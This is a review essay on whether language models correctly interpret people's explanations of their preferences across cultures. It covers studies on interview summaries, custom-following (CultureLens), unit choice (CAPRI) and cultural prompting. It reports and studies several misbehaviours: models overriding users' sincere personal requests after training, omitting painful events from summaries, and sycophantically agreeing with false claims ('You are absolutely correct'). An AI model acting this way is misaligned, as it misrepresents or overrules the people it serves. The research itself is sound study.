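In *Whose Story Gets Told?*, Subbiah, Mian and colleagues (2026) studied summaries of 154 interviews in which Black and white Americans told their life stories as if describing the chapters of a book. Each speaker used about 3,000 words. Because the interviews were private, the researchers used three models small enough to run on their own machines: two versions of Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5.

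Some of the errors are serious. One Black interviewee described growing up in Black communities, with few good experiences of white people, and a model summarized this as "hatred for white people". Another man had done well at school and then become addicted for reasons connected with his family, but the summary described his whole life as revolving around addiction. Both summaries turn a man's circumstances into part of his character. Joan Miller found that Americans explain behavior by character more often than Indians do, and a model could have learned this habit from American text. But the researchers picked these examples for their severity, and two examples can't show how often models make this mistake or whether they make it more often with some speakers.

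The measurements across all the interviews are harder to interpret. The summaries reused speakers' words to about the same extent for every group. On a measure of similarity in meaning, Qwen's summaries were further from the transcripts for Black men than for any other group, and both Llama models did better with white men than with some other groups. Subbiah and colleagues connect this with earlier findings that models handle white mainstream English better than African American Language. However, the measure compares each summary with the transcript. If the models write in standard English, their summaries will more closely resemble the transcripts of people who speak it, even when the summaries are equally accurate for everyone. The measure also relies on a language model, which may have the same trouble with dialect.

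Three psychology students who knew the material rated the summaries directly, which avoids this problem. The table shows their average accuracy ratings on a scale from 1 to 4.

| Model | Black speakers | White speakers | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 2.92 | 3.33 | 3.54 | 2.71 |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 2.88 | 2.54 | 2.96 | 2.46 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 2.71 | 2.71 | 2.92 | 2.50 |

The three models showed no consistent gap by race. One did better with white speakers, one did better with Black speakers, and one did equally well with both. All three did worse with men than with women. This is some evidence against the carry-over view because, as Subbiah and colleagues point out, white men are overrepresented in American training data. But the students rated summaries of only eight interviews, and the four men may have told more complicated stories. The students found racial stereotypes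 only in summaries of Black speakers, in 21% of those by two of the models and 8% of those by the third.

The raters complained most often that the models skipped or played down painful events, a problem with no obvious connection to race or sex. Summaries of one interview consistently left out a brother's death, and another speaker's account of being molested as a child was missing. Subbiah and colleagues suspect the cause is safety training, which may teach models to avoid such subjects. If so, a model can misread someone even when its assumptions about her are right, because its developers taught it not to mention certain subjects. People whose reasons for a preference involve violence or abuse would be at a disadvantage.

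Models also represent minority opinions slightly less well when they summarize many people's views. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) reports on 18 models' summaries of Americans' opinions on public questions, such as tariffs. A small model trained on human ratings scored, from 0 to 1, how well each summary represented each person's opinion. For people who thought most Americans disagreed with them, scores were up to 0.08 lower on tariffs and about 0.02 lower on how AI was changing their lives. When the researchers used software to identify unusual opinions instead, the gaps were 0.03 and 0.04. Splitting the opinions at random gave a gap of at most 0.002, so the differences are real, though small.

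"Minority" here means people with a minority opinion, whatever their background. The two methods picked out mostly different people. Those who felt outnumbered often said ordinary things, but hesitantly. The software found people with unusual reasons, such as someone who supported tariffs because they restart conversations about race. Both groups were less visible in the summaries. This is not quite misreading, because a summary of 1,000 opinions has to leave something out. But an assistant that condenses a long conversation with one person could likewise drop the unusual reason that explains her choice, such as wanting to keep open a shop her grandfather founded.

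Models can also make groups look more alike than they are. In *Machine-Assisted Topic Analysis of Large-Scale Health Experience Data*, a language model interpreted themes that software had extracted from 2,177 British adults' comments on their wellbeing during the pandemic. It found the same broad differences by sex, age and social class as human analysts had, but its descriptions were more general than theirs and overlapped more between groups.

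### Which words count as the reason

A model can reach the same conclusion as a person but base it on different words. Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023), in *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, tested this with an older kind of language model that classifies text rather than chatting. Their analysis covers 744 Black, Latino and white people, with each group split into younger (under 36) and older (over 37). Each person judged about ten short texts. Some decided whether a review was positive or negative, and others answered common-sense questions. Everyone then marked the words that had led them to their answer.

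For 16 models, the researchers calculated which words had most influenced each model's answer and compared them with the words people had marked. They used only texts on which all six groups had given the same answer, so that any difference would be in the reasons. They again used F1 to score the match, this time applied to words. If a person marked three words, and one of them was among the three that most influenced the model's answer, precision, recall and F1 would all be one third.

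On the reviews, the models' words generally matched those of older and white participants best. On the common-sense questions, the match varied little between groups. Larger models gave more correct answers, but their words didn't match the groups' words any more evenly.

The average score was 0.29, and the gap between the groups a model matched best and worst was small, about 0.054 on average. With three marked words per text, that is one more shared word in every six texts.

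The low average score also makes the gaps between groups hard to interpret. People marked roughly 30% of the words, and the researchers had the models pick about as many. Two random selections of that size would have an average F1 of about 0.30, so the models' words were, overall, no closer to people's than random words would have been. The score from random picking also rises with the number of words marked. With random picking, a group that marked 35% of the words would score 0.05 higher than a group that marked 30%, which is almost the whole gap. Jakobsen and colleagues do show that people from different groups point to different words when they agree on the answer, but their evidence that the models' word choices match some groups' better than others' is much weaker.

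*Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) also found little sign of a demographic gap in models' answers. It compared labels from GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Flash with individual people's labels for the same texts, for example on whether a comment was toxic. The models didn't systematically disagree with any demographic group to a substantial degree, and a text's difficulty predicted agreement far better than who had labelled it. This counts against a general tendency of models to side with some groups. But these people were judging what others had written, whereas someone explaining her own choice leaves out things that only she, or people like her, would think of.

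### An experiment to separate the causes

At least four causes could produce the gaps in these studies: the models' cultural assumptions, translation, short or unusual answers, and differences in how the models and experts apply coding rules. These causes can combine. English has one word for "uncle" where Bengali has several, so a translation can remove the detail that would have shown a model which relative the speaker has obligations to.

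An experiment could separate them by changing one thing at a time about the same explanation. Suppose researchers ask people in Bangladesh and the United States to explain a real decision in their own language. Each speaker then picks her actual goal from a plainly worded list that people from both countries helped write. Models read the explanation and pick from the same list. This removes most of the problem with coding rules, since nobody has to learn a special meaning of "aspiration".

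| Possible cause | What the researchers change | Result if this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Coding rules | Use researchers' categories instead of the speakers' list | The gap appears mainly with the researchers' categories |
| Translation | Give the model the original, a human translation or a machine translation | The gap is small with the original and largest with the machine translation |
| Short answers | Compare explanations of equal length, and cut long ones down | The gap disappears at equal length |
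| Unusual answers | Compare speakers whose reasons are equally common in their own community | The gap disappears among equally common reasons |
| Cultural assumptions | Add a sentence stating what the speaker took for granted | Errors fall much more for the Bangladeshi speakers |

A model may be worse at Bengali than at English, so giving it the original Bengali doesn't make the comparison between the two groups equal. The researchers could also translate the Americans' explanations into Bengali and back. If the models then misread Americans as often as Bangladeshis, translation is enough to explain the gap.

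The added sentence is the most informative change and the easiest to get wrong. For the woman who turned down the job, it might be "In my family, the eldest daughter looks after her parents." This states a rule that her neighbours would know, without saying that the rule is why she stayed. Because any extra sentence might help, other copies of her explanation should get an irrelevant sentence of the same length. The researchers should also look at the wrong answers that models give without the added sentence. If assumptions cause these errors, the answers should lean towards the goal the model predicts when it has no information about the speaker.

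Testing human readers on the same explanations would make the results easier to interpret. If Bangladeshi readers understand an explanation that American readers and the model both misread in the same way, the Americans and the model probably lack the relevant background knowledge. If Bangladeshi readers misread it too, the explanation was unclear, and that accounts for most of the model's error.

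The models shouldn't be told which country a speaker comes from, because a label would add a fifth influence to the four that the experiment is meant to separate. When the British study of pandemic comments swapped group labels such as "men" and "women", the model's vocabulary and emotional tone changed.

Such a study would need many more than the eight interviews that Subbiah and colleagues' raters read. Researchers need about 290 speakers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 80% and 70% accuracy at the usual significance level, and about 1,100 in each group for a difference between 80% and 75%. Testing the changes within an explanation takes fewer speakers, because each speaker serves as her own comparison.

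## Whether a stated reason overrides the model's default

Language models usually follow a plain statement of what people do, even when it contradicts their default. They respond less reliably to a statement of what people value, although many explanations of a preference, such as "family comes first", are statements of value. The best evidence comes from two studies published in 2026, one about customs and one about units of measurement. Neither uses people's own explanations of their preferences, so both provide only indirect evidence on whether explaining a preference is enough to override the default.

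### Customs, values and countries

In *The Culture Within*, Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) built CultureLens, a set of 9,261 everyday situations from 75 countries. They took descriptions of customs from the Cultural Atlas, an online reference work, and used a language model to turn each one into a situation, a question and two possible answers. In one situation, a guest at a birthday party in Indonesia hands the host a wrapped present, and the question is what the host should do with it. According to the Cultural Atlas, Indonesians don't open gifts as soon as they receive them, so the reference answer is to set the present aside.

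The researchers put this question to three open models with different information:

- Some prompts gave only the situation and the question.
- Some named the country: the party takes place in Indonesia.
- Some stated the custom: people don't open gifts immediately.
- Some named the country but stated a false custom: people open gifts immediately.
- Some stated a value, which tells the model what matters to people but not what to do. The gift example has none, because the researchers attached values only to the 3,495 situations in which the custom clearly expressed one. In a Thai example, a colleague has presented a project plan full of errors. The custom is to avoid direct criticism, and the value is that avoiding harm or offence to others is important.

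Other prompts combined the country with a true custom, a value or both. The models either chose between the two answers or wrote free-form advice, which is closer to what an assistant does. Two other language models judged whether the free-form advice matched the documented custom, and human annotators agreed with their judgments about 86% of the time. The table gives the share of free-form answers that matched.

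| Information in the prompt | Llama 3.1 (8B) | Gemma 3 (12B) | Qwen 3.5 (27B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation and question only | 44% | 40% | 52% |
| Country | 58% | 63% | 75% |
| Value | 64% | 61% | 75% |
| Custom | 76% | 77% | 82% |
| Country and value | 76% | 78% | 89% |
| Country and custom | 93% | 93% | 96% |
| Country and false custom | 18% | 16% | 43% |

The rows with values cover only the 3,495 situations that include a value. In those situations, the models scored 63%, 69% and 77% when given the country without the value. Giving them the value alone therefore helped roughly as much as giving them the country alone, and adding the value to the country raised scores by a further 8 to 13 points.

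Models did much better with values when they only had to choose between two answers, picking the right one 82% to 94% of the time. They can apparently identify which behaviour a value supports but often don't produce it on their own. In Hungary, it is customary to spend much of one's free time with family. When asked how someone in Hungary should spend a free weekend, Gemma suggested thermal baths, museums and walks. When the prompt also included the value behind the custom, Gemma put visiting family first.

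The woman who turned down the job might give a value as her reason, such as "Family comes first." A custom, such as "In my family, the eldest daughter looks after her parents," would help a model much more, but people tend not to mention such customs.

Both conditions differ somewhat from interpreting an explanation, though. Giving the model the custom makes the task too easy, because the custom practically contains the answer. A model that has just read that people don't open gifts immediately can say that the host should wait without understanding anything about Indonesia. The task may be too hard when the model is given the value. Someone who cares about not giving offence could still point out a colleague's mistakes directly but kindly, so an answer the judges marked wrong may be a reasonable interpretation of the value.

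Stated values helped most when they led away from the models' default answers, which is some evidence that explanations can correct a default. When the country was already given, stating that people want to avoid offending others added only 2 to 6 points, probably because models recommend politeness anyway. Stating that people value authority, dependability or tradition added 11 to 23 points.

### An American default

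When the prompt named no country, the models' advice matched the customs of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States 22 to 26 points more often than those of other countries. Naming the country reduced this gap to between 7 and 9 points.

Arif and colleagues also looked for the default inside the models. A model represents the text it has read so far as a long list of numbers, called its hidden state. The researchers recorded this state just before the first word of the answer, once with the country named and once without, and calculated how far the country's name had moved it:

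shift = length of (state with country − state without country) / length of state without country

A shift of 0.4, for example, means the change is two fifths as long as the original state. If a model already defaults to a certain country, naming that country should change little. The United States had the smallest shift of the 75 countries in all three models. In Llama and Gemma, its shift was about half the average for countries outside the English-speaking five, and in Qwen it was about three quarters of that average.

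The further a country's name shifted a model's internal state, the more naming that country improved the advice for it, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.65. This doesn't prove that the shift causes the improvement, but it fits the idea that models with no other information behave as if they had been told "United States". A small shift would be weak evidence without this correlation, since a model might simply react less to a country it has read about constantly.

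The researchers read 45 answers that clashed with the customs of other countries. In nearly all of them, the model defaulted to a specific recommendation, such as calling a colleague by first name or treating a fifteen-minute delay as unprofessional. These are the manners of a fairly informal American office, so they give little evidence of what the models assume a daughter owes her parents.

### When a statement goes against the default

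For countries outside the English-speaking five, the models followed a true custom 94% to 97% of the time when it matched the answer they would have given anyway, but only 61% to 67% of the time when it didn't. Naming the country raised the lower rate to between 88% and 92%.

For example, Samoans often point at things with their chin. When the prompt stated this custom without mentioning Samoa, Gemma called the prompt a trick question and replied that people point with their fingers. When the prompt named Samoa, Gemma accepted the custom. Qwen described a Saudi gesture for "come here" as incorrect and possibly rude, but told the user "You are absolutely correct" when the prompt mentioned Saudi Arabia.

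Some of this scepticism is reasonable. "Most people point with their chin" is false as a general claim, and without a country the model has no reason to think the sentence is about Samoans. The prompts didn't present the custom as anyone's own, so Arif and colleagues go a little too far in concluding that models disbelieve about a third of users who describe their own custom without naming their country. Saying "in my family" would tell the model whose custom it is, and might work as well as "in Samoa", but nobody seems to have tested it.

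However, models were more likely to follow a custom that went against their default if it came from an English-speaking country. They followed such customs 76% to 77% of the time when no country was named. A person from Australia may therefore need to explain an unusual custom less than a person from Samoa would, and also has fewer customs that go against the model's default.

Once the prompt names a country, the models have the opposite problem and often accept false claims about its customs. Llama dropped an answer that matched the documented custom in 74% of cases when the prompt stated a false one, and Gemma did so in 77%. They adopted true customs that contradicted their earlier answer only slightly more often, in 85% of cases. Qwen distinguished better between the two, changing its answer for 49% of false customs and 85% of true ones.

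The models still had the right answer available, but the false statement about the custom displaced it. The researchers blocked attention, the mechanism that passes information from one part of a text to another, so that the answer could not draw on the words stating the false custom. In situations that the model got right when told only the country, blocking raised the share of correct answers from 26% to 89% in Llama and from 18% to 86% in Gemma. In Qwen, where this method doesn't work, erasing the false custom early in processing raised the share from 53% to 93%.

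Blocking attention in only four of Llama's 32 layers, or six of Gemma's 48, had most of the effect. A true custom influenced the answer at about the same depth as a false one. This suggests the models do little to check the text they are given against what they learned in training, so teaching them more about each country may not help. Training the models on good answers for named countries made them even more likely to accept a false custom.

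How the prompt presented the false custom made a large difference. The table shows how often the models kept to the documented custom instead.

| Presentation of the false custom | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributed to a guide to local customs | 6.5% | 7.5% | 5.0% |
| Stated plainly, after the country | 18.0% | 15.2% | 48.0% |
| Attributed to hearsay | 30.5% | 45.0% | 86.0% |
| Stated plainly, before the country | 38.8% | 43.5% | 80.5% |
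| Followed by "I am not sure this is right" | 43.2% | 59.5% | 91.0% |

It makes sense to trust a guide more than hearsay. But the order of two sentences shouldn't matter, and changing it shifted the result by 21 to 33 points. If order also affects how a model reads explanations, it could interpret a woman's preference differently depending on whether she gives her reason before or after mentioning where she lives.

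The effect of doubt was useful here because the customs were false, but it could be a problem when people explain their real reasons. People often play these down with remarks like "I know it sounds old-fashioned", and a model that returns to its default at any sign of doubt would give their reasons less weight than those of confident speakers. This is a guess, because the researchers changed the presentation only for false customs. If it is right, the effect would add to the slight disadvantage that people who feel outnumbered already have in model-written summaries.

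### People who depart from their group's custom

Arif and colleagues count it as an error when a model is told that Indonesians open gifts immediately, which contradicts the Cultural Atlas, and advises the host to do so. That is right for a false claim about a country. But suppose an Indonesian host truthfully says of her own household, "We always open presents right away." Her statement contradicts the same Cultural Atlas entry, but a system meant to learn her preferences should believe it.

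Bayes' rule shows why a model can be right to believe one statement and doubt another that sounds similar. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one Indonesian family in ten opens presents immediately, and that people whose families do so are 90 times as likely to say so as people whose families don't. When the host says her family does, the odds that it's true rise from 1:9 to 10:1, a probability of 91%. Now suppose a tourist says that Indonesians in general open presents immediately. If the model starts with a 2% probability that this is the general custom, and tourists are five times as likely to say it if it is true, the probability rises only to about 9%. The host has much better evidence about her own family than the tourist has about the country.

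CultureLens doesn't include this distinction because its statements describe customs without specifying whose they are. This matters for the remedy Arif and colleagues propose. They fine-tuned the three models on sample answers, including some that corrected a false custom. When the prompt stated a false custom, the models kept to the documented one 17% to 41% of the time before this training and 85% to 92% of the time afterwards. The trained models did about equally well on eight countries that the researchers had left out of the training.

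The researchers then tested whether the trained models would still respect what one person wants. They rewrote false customs as requests from someone in the situation. For example, a host in a country where guests take off their shoes might ask a guest to keep them on for the evening, and the considerate answer is to do as the host asks. Training the models to resist false claims about a country had made them more likely to overrule people who wanted something unusual. Llama recommended the considerate answer 75% of the time before training and 26% afterwards. Gemma's rate fell from 84% to 36%, and Qwen's from 84% to 21%.

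Adding sincere requests to the training data largely solved this problem in Llama, the only model on which the researchers tried it. Llama then honoured every test request and mentioned the usual custom in 99% of its answers. Its resistance to false customs fell by about 3 points when the prompt named the country and by 14 when it didn't. All the test requests were sincere and had a similar form, so Llama may have learned to recognize that form rather than to distinguish a person's wish from a claim about a country.

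The same training may also make a model discount a user's own explanation of a preference, though this is an inference rather than a finding. In the test, the user reported what somebody else had asked for, and the model gave advice. A user who says "I want" is harder to mistake for someone making a claim about a country, and chatbots are trained heavily to do what users want. But many explanations don't contain the words "I want". Suppose the woman with the job offer has a sister who takes a job abroad and says, "Nobody expects the daughters to stay." If the model has learned that people in her country do expect daughters to stay, it could treat her reason as a factual mistake and correct it. Arif and colleagues warn that a model trained to resist false claims "can dismiss a person who describes a real custom of their own community".

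Models differ in how much weight they give to unusual preferences even without this training. Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026), in *Whose Norms?*, had models choose between a local custom and a personal preference that conflicts with it. In one case, the custom at an Indian dinner is to wait for the host, but one person would rather start while the food is hot. Mistral 7B almost always chose the custom, even when both people in the situation preferred to ignore it. Llama 3.1 and GPT-5.4 mini allowed the preference most often.

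Models set a custom aside most often when the preference was based on taste or identity, less often for health and safety, and least often for habit or convenience. They also allowed preferences more often in Western and Latin American countries than in Asian and Middle Eastern ones. If this regional difference also holds for explanations, models would give the sister's reason less weight in Seoul than in Chicago.

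Advice is different from interpretation, so a model that tells the hungry guest to wait may still have inferred correctly that she would rather eat. GPT-4o also wrote the preferences, so they may be tidier than real ones. Borah and colleagues put some of the same choices to people in five countries, who agreed least when judging situations in their own country. Many people may therefore depart from any given custom, and locals may notice this more than outsiders do. Demographic labels can have a similar effect to a documented custom. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that demographic profiles pulled most models' answers for individuals towards the middle of their group.

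### Knowing where a user is from without using it

A model may also fail to use something it has correctly inferred about a person. Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, tested this with CAPRI, a set of 4,992 English conversations with imaginary users from ten countries. In a typical conversation, the user shows the model a picture of a thermometer and later asks for the temperature. The answer should be 40 °C for a French user and 104 °F for an American. In other conversations, the user asks about distance, speed, room size or price.

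Some of the conversations contain no information about the user, while others contain one or two clues, such as a French phone number or a purchase from the French shop Fnac. In the most explicit version, the user says, "I am from France." The researchers tested whether each model used the right units and separately asked it which country the user was from.

With one clue, the models named the right country about 80% of the time, compared with almost never without a clue. Although the prompt had told them to suit their answers to the user's preferences and cultural background, their choice of units improved much more slowly, from a starting point between 30% and 60%, which they could reach by guessing. With two clues, they almost always knew the country, but their units still lagged behind. Stating the country narrowed the gap for every model except Llama.

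The gap closed when Miao and colleagues told the models to work out the user's background before answering. With this instruction, the best reasoning model in each family chose the right units at least as often as it could name the user's country. Reasoning without the instruction helped less. The models evidently had both facts, that the user was French and that the French use Celsius, but often failed to combine them.

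Larger models were better at this. The researchers looked for reasoning in which the model used the user's country to decide on its answer. With the step-by-step instruction, they found it in 3% of cases for the smallest Gemma 4 model, 37% for a medium-sized one and 93% for the largest. Their search for connecting words such as "so" and "therefore" missed some cases, but the trend is clear. All of these models are small compared with the strongest current ones, which may have closed the gap for units, at least when they reason before answering.

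People don't do this perfectly either. The researchers asked annotators who had lived in each country to play the chatbot. The annotators chose the right units 91% of the time when the user came from their own country, but only 75% when the user was American. Some probably fell back on the units they were used to.

The right unit of measurement depends almost entirely on the country, so units are a good test of whether a model uses what it knows. What a Korean woman means by "family" depends on much more than her country, and a model that automatically applied what it knew about Koreans would often be wrong about her. More importantly for explanations, a model could also know a person's reason and fail to use it. It might correctly report that the woman is staying because her mother is getting older, and still send her jobs in the city. A test that only asked the model to summarize her reason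 would miss this.

#### A default made of different parts

Miao and colleagues also examined what the models assumed when the conversation contained no clues. When asked for the user's country, the models mostly answered that it was unknown, but they named the United States more often than any other country. The larger of the two Qwen models named it 94% of the time. Yet the models mostly answered in metric units, which Americans seldom use for everyday measurements. Prices did fit an American user, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave all of its prices in dollars.

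These models' defaults are therefore not consistently American. They default to the United States and dollars, but to Celsius for oven temperatures. The models may simply produce the most likely answer on each topic, although the frequency of words online doesn't fully explain the results, since imperial units of speed are more common than metric ones in a large collection of web text. We therefore can't infer one part of a default from another. The American office manners in CultureLens and a model's answers about Celsius are both weak evidence about what the model assumes about ageing parents.

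#### "Evening" and "few"

Two other topics in CAPRI are closer to interpreting what somebody says. Studies of people have found that cultures differ over when "evening" begins and how many things count as "a few". The researchers showed the models pictures, such as a clock or a basket of eggs, and asked them to choose a word for the time of day or the quantity. These questions had no right answer, so the researchers measured how often the models' answers changed as information about the user was added.

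The answers for different countries differed more when the models had more clues, and more still when the models reasoned step by step. But the changes were small. For the largest Qwen and Gemma models and Gemini, adding both clues to a neutral conversation changed the answer 6% to 9% of the time, and adding the user's country changed it 3% to 9% of the time.

The changes also don't look very cultural. When Gemini named the time of day for ten clocks, a single clue changed one of its answers from "evening" to "night" for nine of the ten countries. For the basket of eggs, Gemini's neutral answer was "some". It changed to "half" for a user called Lucas who mentioned samba, but went back to "some" when the user said he was from Brazil. Small rewordings with no cultural content might have changed just as many answers, as they do in opinion surveys. So CAPRI gives good evidence that models adapt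 to a nationwide convention if they reason about it, but little evidence that they adapt to what a user means by a vague word.

### Whether explanations are enough

These results only partly support the view that a model's default hardly matters once people give their reasons. Even a false sentence about a country was usually enough to override the default, which is evidence against the idea that models keep American assumptions whatever people tell them.

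But the models did best when the prompt contained both the country and the custom, which left almost nothing to infer. They did worse when given only a value, and worse when the custom went against their default than when it agreed. A typical explanation has both disadvantages if the speaker's background is unfamiliar to the model, because it expresses a value and depends on a custom the speaker doesn't mention. So explanations are most likely to be enough for people who spell out the rules they live by. Migrants may do this more often because they are used to explaining themselves to outsiders, while someone who has always lived in one place may not realize there is anything to explain.

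The ease with which statements override defaults is also less reassuring than it looks. A model that accepts false customs as readily as true ones isn't weighing the speaker's words against its background knowledge, and may be following the most recent instruction. That would be enough for the model to tell the host what to do with a present, but not to predict what the woman will want when her brother comes home.

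### A test with people's own reasons

To test whether stated reasons override defaults, researchers could ask people in several countries to describe a real decision and explain why they made it, including some who followed local custom and some who went against it. Each person would then answer questions about later decisions. The woman with the job offer, for example, might say whether she would want to hear about a job on the coast if her parents moved there. A model would predict each person's answers twice, first from the decision alone and then with the explanation added. Because the questions concern new situations, the model couldn't succeed by repeating the explanation.

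Overall accuracy would be a poor measure of the result. The researchers should report how often an explanation corrects a wrong prediction and how often it spoils a right one. These are related to accuracy as follows:

accuracy with explanation = accuracy without × (1 − spoiling rate) + (1 − accuracy without) × correction rate

Suppose the model's default is right for 80% of people, and explanations correct half of its wrong predictions but turn 5% of its right ones wrong. Accuracy rises only from 80% to 86%, even though explanations correct the prediction for half of the people the model would have misread. The rest of that group are still misread after explaining themselves.

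If explanations are enough to override the model's default, the correction rate should be high everywhere and about the same for people who follow their country's customs and people who don't. A lower rate for people who don't would confirm the worry about dissenters, particularly if it fell further when the prompt named their country. The researchers could also see which kinds of explanation fail by comparing people who state a rule with people who state only a value, and confident speakers with hesitant ones.

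The same material could test the inference about fine-tuning. Some prompts would contain a user's account of a custom in her own family, and others would present the same custom as a stranger's false claim about the whole country. The researchers would run both sets through a model before and after training it to resist false claims. If the training is safe for dissenters, the model should accept the stranger's claim less often after training, but accept the user's account as often as before.

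## Whether telling the model who is speaking helps or stereotypes

Telling a language model where someone comes from usually moves its answers closer to that country's average. For some countries, though, the answers get worse, and the model tends to treat members of a group as more alike than they are. Treating them as alike matters most for someone like the woman who turned down a job because family comes first, since an assistant has to interpret what she in particular means. The evidence comes from surveys, recommendations and data analysis, so it bears only indirectly on how models interpret explanations.

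### Better answers for most countries

The main case for cultural prompting comes from Tao and colleagues, who tested five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o. They used ten survey questions that place a country on a map with two axes, one running from survival values (economic and physical security) to self-expression values (such as tolerance and protecting the environment), and the other from traditional to secular values. Each model answered first as an "average human being", and then as an average human being born and living in each of 107 countries and territories. The model's error for a country is the distance on the map between its answers and those of the people surveyed there.

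For the three newest models, naming the country in the prompt reduced the error for 71% to 81% of countries and territories. GPT-4o's average error fell from 2.42 to 1.57. In the remaining places, naming the country didn't help or increased the error, sometimes by a lot. The table shows GPT-4o's results for Jordan, where the error fell greatly, and for the five places where it rose most.

| Place | Error with no country named | Error with the country named |
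|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 4.10 | 0.36 |
| Finland | 0.20 | 2.43 |
| Luxembourg | 0.59 | 2.72 |
| Andorra | 0.21 | 2.26 |
| Switzerland | 0.45 | 2.48 |
| Taiwan | 2.40 | 3.94 |

Telling the model which country a speaker is from helps only if the model's idea of that country is more accurate than its default. GPT-4o's default was already almost identical to the Finnish average, so naming Finland could hardly help, and any misconception about Finns would do harm. Its default was so far from the Jordanian average that even a rough idea of Jordanians would have been an improvement. For Taiwan, the default was a poor fit, but GPT-4o's idea of Taiwan was even less accurate.

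So a system that adds the user's country to every prompt will probably help the people whom the default suits least, but serve those whom it already suits somewhat worse. That may be worthwhile overall. But about two thirds of GPT-4o's average error remained, and the error could be larger for a particular person than for a national average.

These scores are dated, since OpenAI released the models between 2020 and 2024, but the default that naming a country was meant to correct persists. According to Il Post's *I chatbot sono moderatamente progressisti* (2026), The Economist recently gave World Values Survey questions to 25 leading models, and all but one landed on the self-expression side of the same kind of map. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Flash went further in that direction than Sweden. The exception was Talkie, which was trained on texts from before 1931. None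 of the models resembled Latin American or African countries. The test doesn't show whether newer models respond better when a prompt names a country.

### Naming a culture or writing in its language

Many users never say where they are from, but they do write in their own language. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) compared the effects of prompt language and stated nationality, using 63 survey items, 11 languages and ten models from American, European and Chinese developers, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3. Some prompts were in the local language and asked for a human's answer. Others specified a nationality, such as a prompt in Portuguese or English that asked for a Brazilian person's answer.

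The table shows how well differences between the models' answers for the 11 countries matched differences between people's answers. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match, and 0 would mean no relationship.

| Prompt | Six dimensions from Hofstede's survey | 23 World Values Survey questions |
|---|---|---|
| Local language, no culture named | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Local language, culture named | 0.28 | 0.38 |
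| English, culture named | 0.53 | 0.44 |

Naming the culture helped much more than using its language, and the models did best when the prompt named the culture in English. Changing the language altered their answers about as much as naming a culture did, but many of those changes had little to do with how the countries differ. A woman who explains herself in Hindi therefore can't assume the model has adjusted to her background. Haslett and colleagues likewise found that asking in Chinese did little to reduce models' American lean.

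The best result in the Hofstede survey was for individualism, with a correlation of 0.78 when English prompts named the culture. This suggests that the models can rank countries by individualism fairly well, which is encouraging for interpreting explanations like "family comes first".

But a model can rank countries correctly and still underestimate how much they differ. On the 23 World Values Survey questions, the models' overall pattern of answers for most non-Western countries matched Germans' answers better than those of the people the models were supposed to represent.

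| Culture named in the English prompt | Correlation with people there | Correlation with Germans |
|---|---|---|
| Arab (compared with Egyptians) | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| Brazilian | 0.40 | 0.76 |
| Chinese | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| Indian | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| Iranian | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| Japanese | 0.74 | 0.77 |

A label that moves the answers in the right direction, but not far enough, would explain both tables. Across all the prompts, the models stayed closest to the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. This may be partly due to the choice of questions. Ten of the 23 ask whether things such as abortion and casual sex can be justified, and the researchers chose those ten because people in different countries disagree about them so much. On abortion and homosexuality, the models' answers varied far less between countries than people's did. The tendency toward those four countries'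 values could be weaker on questions about what daughters owe their parents.

Some answers were also caricatures. Answering as a Dutch person, Gemini 1.5 Pro described an ideal job leading bicycle tours past windmills, cheese factories and tulip fields. Llama began several of its Russian answers with "Comrade". A model can evidently exaggerate the outward signs of a nationality without changing the values in its answers enough.

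### Moral values in 48 countries

*Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues, 2026) found a regional pattern in the errors. The researchers asked models to estimate how the average person in each of 48 countries would answer a questionnaire about six moral values: care, equality, proportionality (rewarding people according to their contribution), loyalty, authority and purity. One purity statement is that people should treat the human body as a temple. The researchers then compared the estimates with the answers of 90,802 people.

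The models overestimated the moral concern of people in Western countries such as the United States, Canada and Australia, and underestimated it in Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested AI’s moral compass*, reports that the models overestimated how much people in Western countries value care and authority, and underestimated how much people in most countries, especially less Western ones, value equality and purity. The overall error across all six values was largest for the Middle East and Sub-Saharan Africa.

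Translation doesn't seem to be the cause. The researchers surveyed another 4,666 people in nine countries in languages such as Arabic, Spanish and Urdu, and questioned the models in the same languages. The models still underestimated the moral values of non-Western populations. A second questionnaire, based on a theory of morality as cooperation, showed a similar pattern across 63 countries. However, the main sample came from online surveys, which may attract better-educated and more globally connected people. The team questioned the main models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, in 2024.

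Zewail and colleagues call these errors stereotyping, but a model could also make them by giving every country nearly the same score. Suppose people in one country rate purity at 4.2 out of 5 on average and people in another rate it at 3.0. A model that estimates 3.6 for both is 0.6 too low for the first and 0.6 too high for the second. If non-Western participants generally gave higher ratings, nearly identical scores would explain much of the pattern. This would fit Eriksson and colleagues' finding that models underestimate how much everyday norms differ between societies. It would also mean that the country label changed the model's estimates too little rather than too much.

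Even when a model is told the speaker's country, its starting estimate of what the speaker values can be wrong. Suppose a Moroccan man turns down a job at a casino, saying "it isn't for me". A model that underestimates how much Moroccans care about purity may assume that he dislikes the hours and suggest a day job at another casino.

### One answer for a whole group

Even a model that gets the average right can misjudge how much people vary around it. Wang and colleagues studied this with 3,200 participants and 16 groups in the United States, defined by race, gender, age or disability. Some participants answered open questions as themselves, for example about immigration or what life is like for their group, while others answered as if they belonged to another group. Four models, including GPT-4, then answered as members of each group, 100 times per question.

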